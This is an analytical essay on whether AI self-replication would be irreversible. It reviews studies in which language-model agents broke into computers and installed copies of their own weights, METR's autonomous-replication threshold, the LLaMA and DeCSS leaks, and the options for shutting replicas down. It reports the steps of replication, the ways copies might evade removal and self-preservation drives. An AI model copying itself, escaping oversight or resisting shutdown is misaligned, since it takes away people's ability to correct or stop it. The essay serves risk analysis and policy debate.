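# Is AI self-copying a point of no return? The irreversibility argument examined

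## What an AI system copies, and who says it cannot be undone

AI researchers use "self-replication" to mean that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Malicious software has copied itself between computers for decades. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, could do the same. Some of them argue that self-replication on a large scale would be irreversible, because no company or government could find and stop every copy once they were running on enough computers that no single party controls. How far this is true depends on practical details, starting with what the system has to copy and what the copy needs on the new machine.

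### The parts of a working copy

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training is a long computation that adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The weights determine how the model behaves, and whoever has the file can run the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 122 billion weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), a study from the safety group Palisade Research, reports that its file is about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per weight. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the weights of the top downloadable models take up around 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying the file produces an exact duplicate and leaves the original in place.

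Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes far less hardware than training one. According to Barnett, training a leading model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 graphics processors (the chips on which most AI systems run), while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Palisade's team ran the 122-billion-weight Qwen model on two high-end processors, which cloud companies rent out for $5 to $8 an hour in total, and a smaller Qwen model with 27 billion weights on one older processor at $1 to $2 an hour. So very few organisations can make a leading model, but many people and firms own or can rent a machine that runs a fairly capable one. Preventing the spread of models is therefore much easier before they are trained than after.

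Weights alone only turn text into more text. To act, a model needs a harness, the software around it that lets it issue commands, keep notes and work over many steps. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how this software, which it calls scaffolding, works. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action available. The model writes down what it would do next, sometimes after reasoning about it. The harness carries out that action on a computer, for instance by running a command or opening a web page, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model, and the cycle repeats. In one of the paper's tests, an agent (a model together with its harness) took more than a hundred actions in this way.

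To make a working copy in the Palisade experiments, the agent first had to gain access to a computer with enough disk space for the weights and graphics processors with enough memory to run them. It then had to find its own weights file, transfer it, install and start the inference software, and check that the copied model answered. It also had to copy the harness and the prompt, the written instruction that states the task. Without a harness and a prompt, the copied model only answers questions when somebody asks. For the spread to continue, someone or something also has to launch the new agent so that it looks for the next machine.

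Air and colleagues stress that a finished copy has no external dependencies, because it has its full weights and runs its own inference. This makes it independent of the parent machine, but it still depends on the computer it runs on, the electricity and whoever administers both.

Some AI agents can replicate without copying a model's weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and a freely available framework and rely on a language model for the thinking. Such an agent can replicate by copying only the text files, but it depends more on outside resources. If a company runs the model, that company can close the account. The claim of irreversibility is strongest for copies that include the model's weights.

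### Who can switch a model off

Most people who use a leading commercial model never have access to its weights. The model runs on servers the developer controls, and customers send it text and receive answers over the internet. The developer can limit, replace or withdraw such a hosted model, and a government knows which company to order to do so. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could carry out the order because it controlled access to the models.

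In the Palisade experiments, Claude and GPT models took part only as hosted services, so they could not transfer their own weights. The researchers gave them the weights of a Qwen model to copy instead. A leading hosted model could replicate itself only if someone first leaked or stole its weights, or if the model got them out of the developer's systems on its own.

That obstacle is absent from the start with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Its developer cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of transferring them from its own machine. It had worked out that the same file was available there, and wiping the parent machine would not have removed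 that source.

Whether anyone can stop a set of copies then depends on where they run. One administrator can shut down a hundred copies in a company's data centre in an afternoon. If the copies are on machines with a hundred owners in thirty countries, each owner has to act separately, and some may not know that they have a copy, may not care or may want to keep it. Independent compute here means computers under separate owners, accounts or jurisdictions. Distance alone does not make compute independent. In Palisade's most striking demonstration, a Qwen model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, but the researchers had rented all four machines and ended the experiment when they chose.

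### From an evaluation threshold to a "point of no return"

Warnings that AI systems might work against their own shutdown are older than language models. Air and colleagues cite Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) for the idea that an agent is more likely to reach a long-term goal if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and is not turned off. This gives a system a reason to spread, whatever its goal. It does not establish whether any system could spread, or whether people could reverse the result.

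Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention* that METR proposed the capability's current name, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), in July 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under its definition, set out by Kinniment and colleagues, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things on its own: make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its weights and harness on new systems and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. ARA therefore requires much more than self-replication. A system that copies itself once, onto a machine that a researcher has prepared for it, has shown only part of one of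 these abilities.

The definition deliberately excludes escape from the developer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still apply if somebody leaked or stole the weights, since the system would then not need to break out. A model can therefore count as capable of ARA while it runs on its developer's servers under full control.

Kinniment and colleagues measured ARA because it limits what safety testing can establish. An evaluator who tests a model learns what it can do with a certain amount of time and money. Once a system can multiply outside human control, the evaluator must consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which might buy more hardware, retrain themselves or even train more advanced successors. That makes it much harder to put an upper bound on the harm. This claim is more modest than irreversibility, and it would hold even if people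 could eventually track down every copy. It also concerned future systems, since the four agents that METR tested in 2023 managed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and the researchers judged them far from capable of ARA.

A stronger version of the claim appeared in May 2024, when Segerie (2024) wrote in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the more he thought about it, the more he believed "we are approaching a point of no return". He regarded the open release of models as a severe threat and wanted a nonproliferation treaty. One commenter was more worried about the millions of other, possibly misaligned models that people would deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks, since replicating systems would constantly have to fend off human efforts to detect and shut them down. The reply was that although defences would slow replicators a lot, a system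 whose only goal is to clone itself needs only to cover its own costs, not outdo its rivals.

Groups of AI experts also named self-replication a red line in 2024, meaning something no AI system should be able or allowed to do. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, in an abstract that SoylentNews reproduced in February 2025, wrote that self-replication is "widely recognized" as one of the few red-line risks of advanced AI, and warned that chains of copies could end in "an uncontrolled population of AIs". A red line need not be a point of no return, though the two are easy to confuse. People can want to forbid a capability because it is dangerous, or because it is a convenient place to stop, without believing that its use could never be reversed.

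Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, treat replication as an existential risk because it could mean a permanent loss of human control. They argue that a system spread across the world's infrastructure would escape measures such as shutting down servers, and that the copies best at evading detection and earning money would crowd out the rest. They describe the end state as one "where human oversight becomes impossible to restore". They credit the phrase "point of no return" to unnamed researchers, but Segerie had used it himself sixteen months earlier, so its appearance in a textbook is not much evidence of a wider consensus.

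### The claim in 2026

Palisade's May 2026 study brought the argument to a general audience because it reported what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first case of a model breaking into a computer and setting up a full working copy of itself there. Jeffrey Ladish, the group's director and a co-author of the study, told The Guardian that the time was close when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", a statement Futurism repeated. The study makes a weaker claim, describing a population of agents with "no single off switch" that no one owns and no one can *easily* shut down. Most of the dispute is over whether shutting down such agents would be impossible or only difficult. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using such agents than about an AI running wild on its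 own.

Barnett makes the claim most systematically. He lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and grades each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. He gives the worst grade to "Release of autonomous AI models", by which he means systems capable of ARA. The grades are his own judgement, and he attaches no probabilities to them. He also notes that some systems might spread widely yet remain far from able to cause large-scale harm, a qualification that shorter versions of the claim tend to omit. Developing a catastrophically dangerous model, which can happen well before any agent copies itself, gets the worst grade too, even if the model is never released, because no method exists for proving to other states that every copy of the weights is gone.

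On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, a company that sells access to hosted models, also warned that replicating models would be hard to shut down because there is no central switch-off point, according to The Straits Times article *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic had looked at small models, with fewer than 30 billion weights, and at poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and Android television boxes. The models could perform many of the steps needed to replicate but struggled to complete the whole sequence. If they kept improving at their past rate, Anthropic expected them to replicate autonomously by the end of the year, though probably slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI had both loosened their own rules on replication.

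The same list of parts also gives reasons to doubt that copying is irreversible. Every copy runs on somebody's computer, and the owner or hosting provider can remove the copy once they notice it. A copy that nobody pays for or repairs will eventually fail. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted by Futurism, thinks owners would notice early, because an agent that sends 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new host is very conspicuous.

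## The argument step by step, and what "irreversible" means in it

Warnings that nobody could shut down a rogue AI pack several claims into one sentence, and the evidence for those claims is uneven. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Copies of the system run on independent compute.
2. Any surviving copy can restart the spread, so people must remove all of them.
3. No party can find and reach every copy.
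4. The copies persist, or multiply at least as fast as people remove them.
5. Therefore a recall fails.
6. People must prevent an event that they cannot recall, whatever its probability.

Lines 1 to 4 describe the copies and the people trying to remove them. Line 5 follows from those four lines, and line 6 is a judgement about what people ought to do.

### Which premises are technical and which are political

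Premise 1, that the copies run on independent compute, is a technical claim about a particular outbreak, and a list of the machines would settle it. If most copies were in accounts with two or three cloud companies, those companies could shut them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave some reason to doubt the premise in February 2026. Models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a cloud computer, and they had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings. But an agent that breaks into a machine doesn't have to pass an identity check, and Air and colleagues demonstrated such a break-in three months later. The same researchers expect each generation of models to bring replication closer to cheap, common hardware, where containment becomes much harder.

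The evidence is still limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies by how well each measured what it claimed to measure and how far its results would apply to real use. Only two dealt with autonomous replication, and their results conflicted, so the reviewers rated the evidence "speculative". The review covers systems only up to mid-2025.

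Premise 2 combines a technical claim with a piece of logic. If one survivor is enough to restart the spread, then removing 99 per cent of the copies does not rule out a second outbreak. But one survivor is enough only if it has a harness, a machine with enough memory and a supply of further machines that it can enter. If owners repaired their security flaws during the first outbreak, it may have nowhere to go. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) still gives a reason to take the premise seriously. A system that works against its pursuers might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start again once the emergency measures end, so people who lifted those measures too early would have to start over. The conclusion "so people must remove all of them" also follows only if the goal is to rule out another outbreak. A government that only wants to keep the copies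 few and weak can accept that a survivor might restart the spread and still see no need to remove every one.

In premise 3, finding the copies is a technical problem and making their owners act is a political one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents work across company boundaries, covers both. It attributes the failure of a shutdown to an "absence of convening authority", meaning that nobody has the power to order a shutdown across all the systems involved. It also uses the term "shadow population" for copies that keep running after a company believes it has decommissioned them, which is a failure to find them.

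A complete list of hosts would refute premise 3 if somebody had authority over each host, even if nobody had authority over all of them. Each owner could unplug their own machine, so the owners together could shut down every copy even if no single party could reach them all. "No single off switch" is therefore a weaker claim than "no way to switch them all off", though people often cite the first as evidence for the second.

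Premise 4 is about rates, which people could in principle measure. If each copy produces, on average, less than one new copy before someone removes it or it breaks down, the population shrinks. That average depends partly on how visible the copies are, and a large population that steals money or computing power is easier to notice than a small, quiet one. Premise 4 also determines how much premise 3 matters. Nobody needs a complete list of the copies if they disappear faster than they reproduce, but if they neither disappear nor multiply, getting rid of them depends on whether someone can find them.

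These premises imply that a recall would fail, but only while they remain true. Investigators may get better tools, owners will replace their hardware, and states that refused to cooperate may change their minds. Anyone who calls the spread irreversible is predicting that the ability to find copies will never overtake the copies' ability to hide. Gruetzemacher argues instead that preparation can move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly", for instance with chips that run autonomous systems only with cryptographic authorisation, or physical switches that let people cut the power quickly. If he is right, how reversible an outbreak is depends partly on what people built before it.

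Line 6 is an ethical and political claim, and one irreversible event that people rightly permit is enough to refute it. Publishing a novel is such an event. No publisher could recover every copy a year later, and nobody thinks that this alone is a reason to forbid novels. A more careful version of the line would rest on the value of keeping a choice open until we know more, and would depend on how bad the loss might be.

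Writers who take irreversibility seriously often do not go as far as line 6. Grey and Segerie report that irreversibility leads some researchers to give weight to unlikely but extreme disasters alongside present harms. Uuk and colleagues accept that a loss of control could be irreversible, but they recommend sustained spending on better tests and warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

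### Four things that people might be unable to undo

"Irreversible" is ambiguous in this argument. It could describe the existence of the weights, the operation of the agents, the damage they do, or the knowledge that replication is possible.

Weights may be impossible to get rid of even if the model never copies itself. Barnett says deletion is hard to prove because developers train leading models on many machines at once, with numerous instances of the weights on different hardware and intermediate versions saved along the way. Someone might also reconstruct the weights by measuring the chips' physical behaviour, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett allows that authorities might stop the weights from spreading further if only a limited group had received them, but it would again be hard to verify that nobody had passed them on.

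A recall tries to stop agents from running. This can be done one machine at a time, because a copy stops when its machine does, even if its files remain on the disk. People can easily mistake evidence about files for evidence about running agents. Once a popular open-weight model has been downloaded, nobody can withdraw its files from the internet, and this is true even of the great majority of such models that have never replicated.

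*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, placed 12 published loss-of-control scenarios on two scales from 0 to 100. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which can differ from how hard it is to stop the agent. If an agent destroys a hospital's only set of patient records, the records stay lost after someone switches the agent off. Conversely, an agent might run for years on a forgotten server without harming anyone.

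Knowledge is probably the hardest of the four to reverse. Air and colleagues could shut down their rented machines, but anyone who reads their study learns that a model can copy itself, and roughly how. Recalling every copy wouldn't erase that knowledge. Barnett gives continued algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for training models, the same "almost impossible" grade as the release of autonomous models, presumably because researchers can't unlearn a better method.

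### Impossible, or only too expensive

Something is strictly irreversible if nothing people could physically do would undo it. It is practically irreversible if people could undo it, but doing so is so costly, slow or contested that nobody does. Gruetzemacher adopts the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, which covers both. Under that definition, nobody controls the AI systems in question, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Gruetzemacher then separates the two cases because they call for different preparations. If recovery would be extremely costly, people need a response plan. If it would be impossible, only changing conditions beforehand would help.

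Copying alone does not make the operation of agents strictly irreversible. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would depend on: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. It would need all five to function globally, but could survive locally with only some of them. People can stop the agents as long as they control the power stations, though they may not be willing to accept the consequences. His most severe class of response is shutting down power and production, which would have catastrophic side effects that governments would accept only to prevent something worse. He notes that losing power could directly affect life support equipment for billions of people.

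Barnett cites research on similarly extreme measures, including setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disrupt electronics on the ground and trying to shut down the global internet. He thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses. But people could still enter a shielded data centre or cut its power, so his example is better evidence that shutdown "could prove extraordinarily difficult", as he puts it, than that it would be "impossible".

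Definitions also differ over *who* has lost control. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), a newsletter piece from the Institute for Security and Technology, control is lost when "a human operator" can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. Uuk and colleagues ask whether the developer can still reliably predict or steer the system. A company whose model weights have been stolen may have lost control in that sense, even if the firm hosting the stolen copy could delete it in a minute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a much higher bar by requiring that nobody has control. Stix and colleagues found that definitions also disagree about whether control can be recovered. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that a loss of control is irreversible, while the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report suggests that there is no clear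 path back.

Responders can stop once eradication is complete, but they must continue suppression for as long as surviving copies can spread. Suppression can begin sooner, however, and doesn't require a complete list of hosts. Gruetzemacher combines the two in sequence. During containment, a system may survive as long as it cannot operate freely, and responders must then neutralise the threat before they lift the restrictions. His "neutralise" falls somewhere between suppression and eradication, since a surviving copy that can no longer act may not be worth finding and removing.

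### Three imagined cases

Suppose a harmless model has spread to a million machines. It copies itself, answers no questions and attacks only what it must to make its next copy. All four premises about the copies could still hold, in which case every attempt at recall would fail and the agents' operation would be irreversible in practice. Barnett concedes that some ARA-capable systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, yet his worst grade covers the release of autonomous models in general, including harmless ones. This is consistent if the grade measures only how hard a release is to undo, but then it cannot also serve as a measure of danger.

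The case stays harmless only if the model is small enough to run on capacity that nobody misses. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues reported for their smaller Qwen model, a million copies would use $1 million to $2 million worth of computing every hour. Owners would want that computing back, and some of the machines would be doing work that matters. Even this expensive version would mean a large bill and a reason for a clean-up, but it falls well short of a reason to prevent the event whatever that takes.

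Next, suppose that a dangerous model is running on three known servers. Premise 1 is doubtful and premise 3 is false if the three owners cooperate, since they could shut it down within the hour. This model may be far more dangerous than the million harmless copies, although its operation is far easier to reverse. But nobody can prove that no fourth copy of the weights exists, and whatever the model did before the shutdown may be permanent. If a state owns one of the servers and refuses to switch it off, investigators cannot stop that copy even though they know where it is. Better detection would not help, because the obstacle is purely political.

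The last case is a dangerous model whose copies all fail within a month, perhaps because they run out of money or depend on one security flaw that owners gradually repair. A recall during that month would fail because nobody could find all the copies, but none is needed, because premise 4 is false and the operation ends by itself. An outbreak can therefore be impossible to recall while it lasts and still not be irreversible. The model could still do serious harm in that month, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and it may leave behind idle copies that a person could restart. The harm it could do in a month is a good reason to prevent the outbreak, whether or not a recall is possible.

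### From copies that survive to harm that lasts

Much of the argument's force comes from reading "nobody can eradicate them" as "nobody can control them". People can control the copies, in the sense that matters for safety, without eliminating every one, as long as they keep what the copies do within tolerable limits. A small population short of resources may stay within those limits indefinitely. Premises 1 to 4 support the claim about eradication, but they don't establish how much damage a survivor can do, how much computing power it can hold or how quickly people would notice if it became more active.

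Stix and colleagues' scheme allows for this difference. They call an event a "deviation" if it causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, and a "bounded" loss of control if it does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. They reserve "strict" loss of control for events that are both maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. Copies that nobody can completely remove could belong in any of the three categories. Even specialists can find the categories hard to apply. Uuk and colleagues, summarising the scheme, give bounded loss of control *low* persistence, which fits poorly with a definition that calls it difficult to contain.

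According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an argument for existential catastrophe has to show that a hazardous process would have real effects, spread widely, defeat attempts to intervene, cause a disaster on the scale of civilisation and then defeat attempts to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence and that support for one does not carry over to the next. The argument from self-copying covers only the spread and the failure of one kind of intervention. It does not address what the copies do to anyone, or whether people could recover from it. Grey and Segerie define an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential, so a permanent population of AI agents meets that definition only if the agents also prevent such a recovery.

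A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that a capable survivor may grow more dangerous with time. We can't rule out that a population that does little harm today, but that nobody can eradicate, will be able to do serious harm in ten years. Clumsy attempts at removal could make matters worse by eliminating the conspicuous copies and leaving the ones that hide well. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" allows for this worry, since it includes systems that are not dangerous now but that someone could make dangerous by modifying them.

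However, a model that escaped in 2026 will be the same model in 2028 unless something changes it, and anyone defending the argument has to explain what would. A copy might train itself further, or save money and rent better hardware. Most simply, it could download a newer open-weight model and run that in the old harness. Barnett also cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If that continues, a fixed stock of stolen machines could support more ambitious training later than it can now.

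Sceptics can answer that everyone else's models improve in the same ways and on far more hardware, so a suppressed population would probably fall further behind the people trying to contain it. This answer is convincing as long as AI companies keep improving their models. It weakens if governments decide to slow them down, because the surviving agents would not comply and might catch up. The survivors could then matter much more than before, which bears directly on Barnett's subject, the ability of governments to restrain AI development.

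The reply preserves part of the argument, but the case for prevention now depends on how likely a survivor is to become dangerous, how soon, and whether people would notice in time to respond. A defender who relies on these probabilities can no longer say that people must prevent the spread "whatever its probability". No one can yet say when the danger becomes permanent, either. Barnett accepts that his pathways have no clear "points of no return" and that people may recognise a threshold only after passing it. He takes this as a reason for governments to act early, but it is also a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that a particular release has already passed one.

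## Leaked weights that sit idle and agents that keep themselves running

The most familiar argument that nobody could recall an AI model is that nobody can recall a leaked file. The comparison is partly literal, since model weights are a file and a well-known set of them leaked in 2023. It supports the claim of irreversibility for the weights themselves. But an agent that keeps itself running needs much more than a file, and most of what makes leaked data durable doesn't apply to it.

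### How LLaMA got out

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, LLaMA outperformed OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested. Researchers could download the weights only if Meta approved their application and they agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the whole LLaMA package on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

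The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server for a company or a court to switch off. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the link "quickly proliferated" and that various torrents soon offered the model. Someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own project page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Vice described this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

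Meta first gave LLaMA's weights to a limited group of researchers, and they were public within a week. This makes Barnett's suggestion that authorities might stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group look optimistic. However, Meta was relying on the researchers to keep to a licence, so the leak is weak evidence about weights that a company or government guards closely.

Meta then asked websites to take the copies down, and some did. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project called llama-dl, and said that most of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories (project folders). But llama-dl was a short script that fetched the weights from somewhere else, so taking down the repositories did not remove the weights.

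The directions for downloading the weights, llama-dl, also came back online. Plagiarism Today's copyright news column, *3 Count*, reported that GitHub restored them after the user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. Meta apparently took no further legal action. GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* says that after a counter-notice, GitHub puts the content back within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. It also warns that copyright generally doesn't protect data. Meta would have had to sue to keep llama-dl offline, and a court might not have treated a file of numbers as Meta's property.

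In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". LLaMA has remained available so far. The website Hugging Face removed copies at Meta's request in March 2023, but by February 2025 it was hosting a re-upload of the smallest version, *llama 7B*, with 193,615 downloads in a month. One program can download a file many times, so this isn't a count of people. Users had also made 590 adapters for this version, which are small files that change how a model behaves.

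The largest version of LLaMA 1 was still on Hugging Face in September 2026, as *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF*, and was downloaded 270 times in a month. The uploader had converted the weights to a newer format because the original had become "really hard to use with modern tools". Intact weights can still become hard to run if nobody updates their format.

Meta soon stopped trying to remove copies of LLaMA, so the leak doesn't show that a determined owner must fail. The company released later versions for anyone to download, which left it little reason to chase copies of the first. But even an owner who acts quickly may be too late. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people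 had downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere.

### A program that courts tried to suppress

The film industry fought much harder over DeCSS, a small program from 1999 that removes the scrambling on DVDs so they can be copied. The California Court of Appeal set out the history in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). Programmers had discussed how to defeat the scrambling for months, and one had advised the others to download any working code and "get it spread around as widely as possible" before the lawyers arrived. DeCSS appeared online on 6 October. Between 4 and 23 November the industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 of the 66 sites came down. The program's presumed author also removed it from his site, but a link to it was back there a month later.

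In late December the association that licensed the scrambling system sued the operators of every offending site it could identify. It told the court that at least 118 web pages, in 11 American states and 11 countries, had carried the program or links to it, and that about 93 still did. The lawsuit led supporters to spread the code further by handing out disks at the courthouse, printing parts of the program on T-shirts and holding contests for new ways to distribute it.

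A judge ordered the defendants to stop in January 2000, reasoning that the industry would otherwise lose its secret for good. Four years later the appeal court found that the order had never been justified, because the evidence did not show that the information was still secret at the time. The law protects a trade secret only while it remains secret, so the information had spread too quickly for there to be a legal ground for stopping it.

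Film studios did better in the federal courts in New York, though they did not get rid of the program either. Once the defendants could no longer post DeCSS themselves, they linked to many other sites that still offered it, as the trial court recounted in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). The court banned the links too, and an appeal court upheld the ban. But the orders bound only the defendants, and other people held most of the copies.

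Model weights are easier to suppress than DeCSS because the files are much larger. DeCSS was short enough to print on a T-shirt, but the biggest LLaMA model takes up 121 gigabytes at full precision, so a website that offers it needs a lot of storage and bandwidth. Compression reduces this difference. The Hugging Face page also offers the model at 36.6 gigabytes, the size its uploader recommends, and at 13.7 gigabytes with a significant loss of quality.

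### Why the files are still there

Both files persist because copying a file is much easier than removing every copy. Someone can copy a file with one command. To remove a copy, the owner has to find it, work out who is hosting it, send a notice and perhaps go to court, then repeat this for the next one. Anyone who kept a private copy can undo all of that by uploading it again. A stored copy also needs no upkeep. On an unplugged hard drive, it uses no electricity and sends no traffic, and the drive's owner may have forgotten that it exists.

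How long a leak lasts also depends on how many people want the file. Volunteers hosted copies of LLaMA and DeCSS, replaced those that disappeared and, for LLaMA, kept the format up to date. Leaked files that nobody wants probably disappear unnoticed, so they don't become famous examples. LLaMA and DeCSS show how durable a leak can be when thousands of people want the contents, but ordinary leaks are probably less durable.

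### Four states of a copy

An *idle copy* is a stored weights file that does nothing until someone runs it. It lasts until someone deletes it or the disk fails. If the file is public, other people also have copies on their disks.

When a person runs the model on their own computer or a rented one, it answers prompts or carries out tasks that the person sets. Vice reported that 4chan users were claiming to do this with LLaMA within days of the leak. The model keeps running while that person wants it and has the hardware, and stops when they close the program. Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and took it offline shortly afterwards because of its false and troubling answers. Taking it offline did not remove the LLaMA weights from the internet.

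An *operator-dependent agent* has a harness and can act over many steps without supervision, but it relies on somebody else's account or money. It stops running when the operator stops paying or the hosting company closes the account. Palisade's copies in four countries were operator-dependent because they ran on machines the researchers had rented.

A *self-maintaining agent* secures its own hardware, funds and repairs without human help. It would keep running until people removed its copies faster than it could replace them, or until it could no longer get the machines and money it needed. The small models that Anthropic tested in 2026 still struggled to complete a single replication, which is only part of what self-maintenance requires.

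The four premises about copies fit these states very unevenly:

| State of the copy | 1. Runs on independent compute | 2. A survivor can restart the spread | 3. Nobody can find and reach every copy | 4. Persists or multiplies despite removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle copy | No, because it does not run | Only if a person or an agent starts it | Yes, once the file is public | Yes, while people keep storing it |
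| Model run by a person | Yes, if many people run it | Only if the person sets it up to spread | Largely, because private use is hard to see | While people want to use it |
| Operator-dependent agent | Often not, if a few hosts hold the accounts | Only while an operator supports it | Doubtful, because accounts leave records | Until the operator or the host ends it |
| Self-maintaining agent | Yes, if it spreads across many owners | Yes, if it can find new machines | Open, because its activity can give it away | Open, because it depends on the rates |

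LLaMA and DeCSS are good evidence for premises 3 and 4 in the first row. The warning that nobody could shut down a rogue AI is about the last row, where both premises are still open. A running agent can't stay hidden the way an idle file can, because it has to occupy a processor, draw power and exchange data with other machines, and someone has to pay for all of this. If the machine's owner is paying, they may notice a slow computer or a high bill. If the agent is paying, it has to earn or steal the money, and either leaves records. Unlike an idle file, which consumes nothing, the agent needs money and machines, and investigators can make both harder to get even while they don't know where all its copies are.

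An active agent would also have an advantage that no file has, because it could make its own copies. DeCSS survived because people were angry enough to keep reposting it, but a self-maintaining agent could persist even if nobody wanted it to. It might also react to a takedown, such as by moving to another machine when the current machine's owner starts to investigate. Any argument from the leaks that agents are easier to suppress than files has to account for this advantage, and the leaks provide no evidence of how large it would be.

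### The idle file as a reserve

A defender of the irreversibility claim can accept everything so far and still object that idle copies and running agents are not really separate, because an idle copy can be used to start a new agent. If governments switched off every running agent but the weights remained on thousands of disks, any of the disks' owners could start an agent again the next day. So could another kind of AI agent that, like some of Palisade's, can identify where to download the file. Starting a stored model is also easy. The Hugging Face page for the largest LLaMA gives a single command that downloads and runs it, provided the user has installed one free program and has enough memory.

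Barnett strengthens the objection by arguing that it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running a released model if it is small enough to run on unmonitored hardware. He thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be that small. Authorities would then have to monitor even small clusters of chips.

Barnett also argues that a reserve may exist even when nothing has leaked. He calls the verified deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" because ordinary training leaves behind many copies and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions). Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not prove deletion, he argues, because somebody might still have extracted the weights from the hardware. He therefore wants monitoring to begin once a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, covering what the developer runs, with continued surveillance in case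 the weights leak. He concedes that someone may have taken the weights before the surveillance began.

Unlike the LLaMA leak, Barnett's problem is about proving that a model has been deleted. A developer might delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival government that it had. This matters a great deal for a treaty under which each side gives up its dangerous models only if the other does, but less for a company that only wants to get rid of its own model, which may well succeed without being able to prove it.

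The reserve objection is right that the model can be restarted after every agent is shut down, as long as the file survives, but this does not show that the population would recover. A restart produces only one running agent, which faces the same obstacles as a lone survivor of the first outbreak, and people will know what to look for. If no agent is running, the restart has to come from a person or from a small program that a person or an agent left behind for that purpose. Security software can search for such a program, and police and courts can investigate and punish anyone who restarts the model. With thousands of copies of the file in circulation, though, it takes only one person willing to run that risk.

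The objection also applies to every popular open-weight model, because each already has a reserve of this kind. When Palisade's agents copied the Qwen weights, they therefore didn't make them any harder to erase. For these models, the irreversible step was the developer's decision to publish the weights. But if a hosted model like Claude or GPT copied its own weights to machines that its developer couldn't reach, the escape itself would create the reserve. Even if the machines' owners shut down every running agent within a week, the developer would still be unable to withdraw the model.

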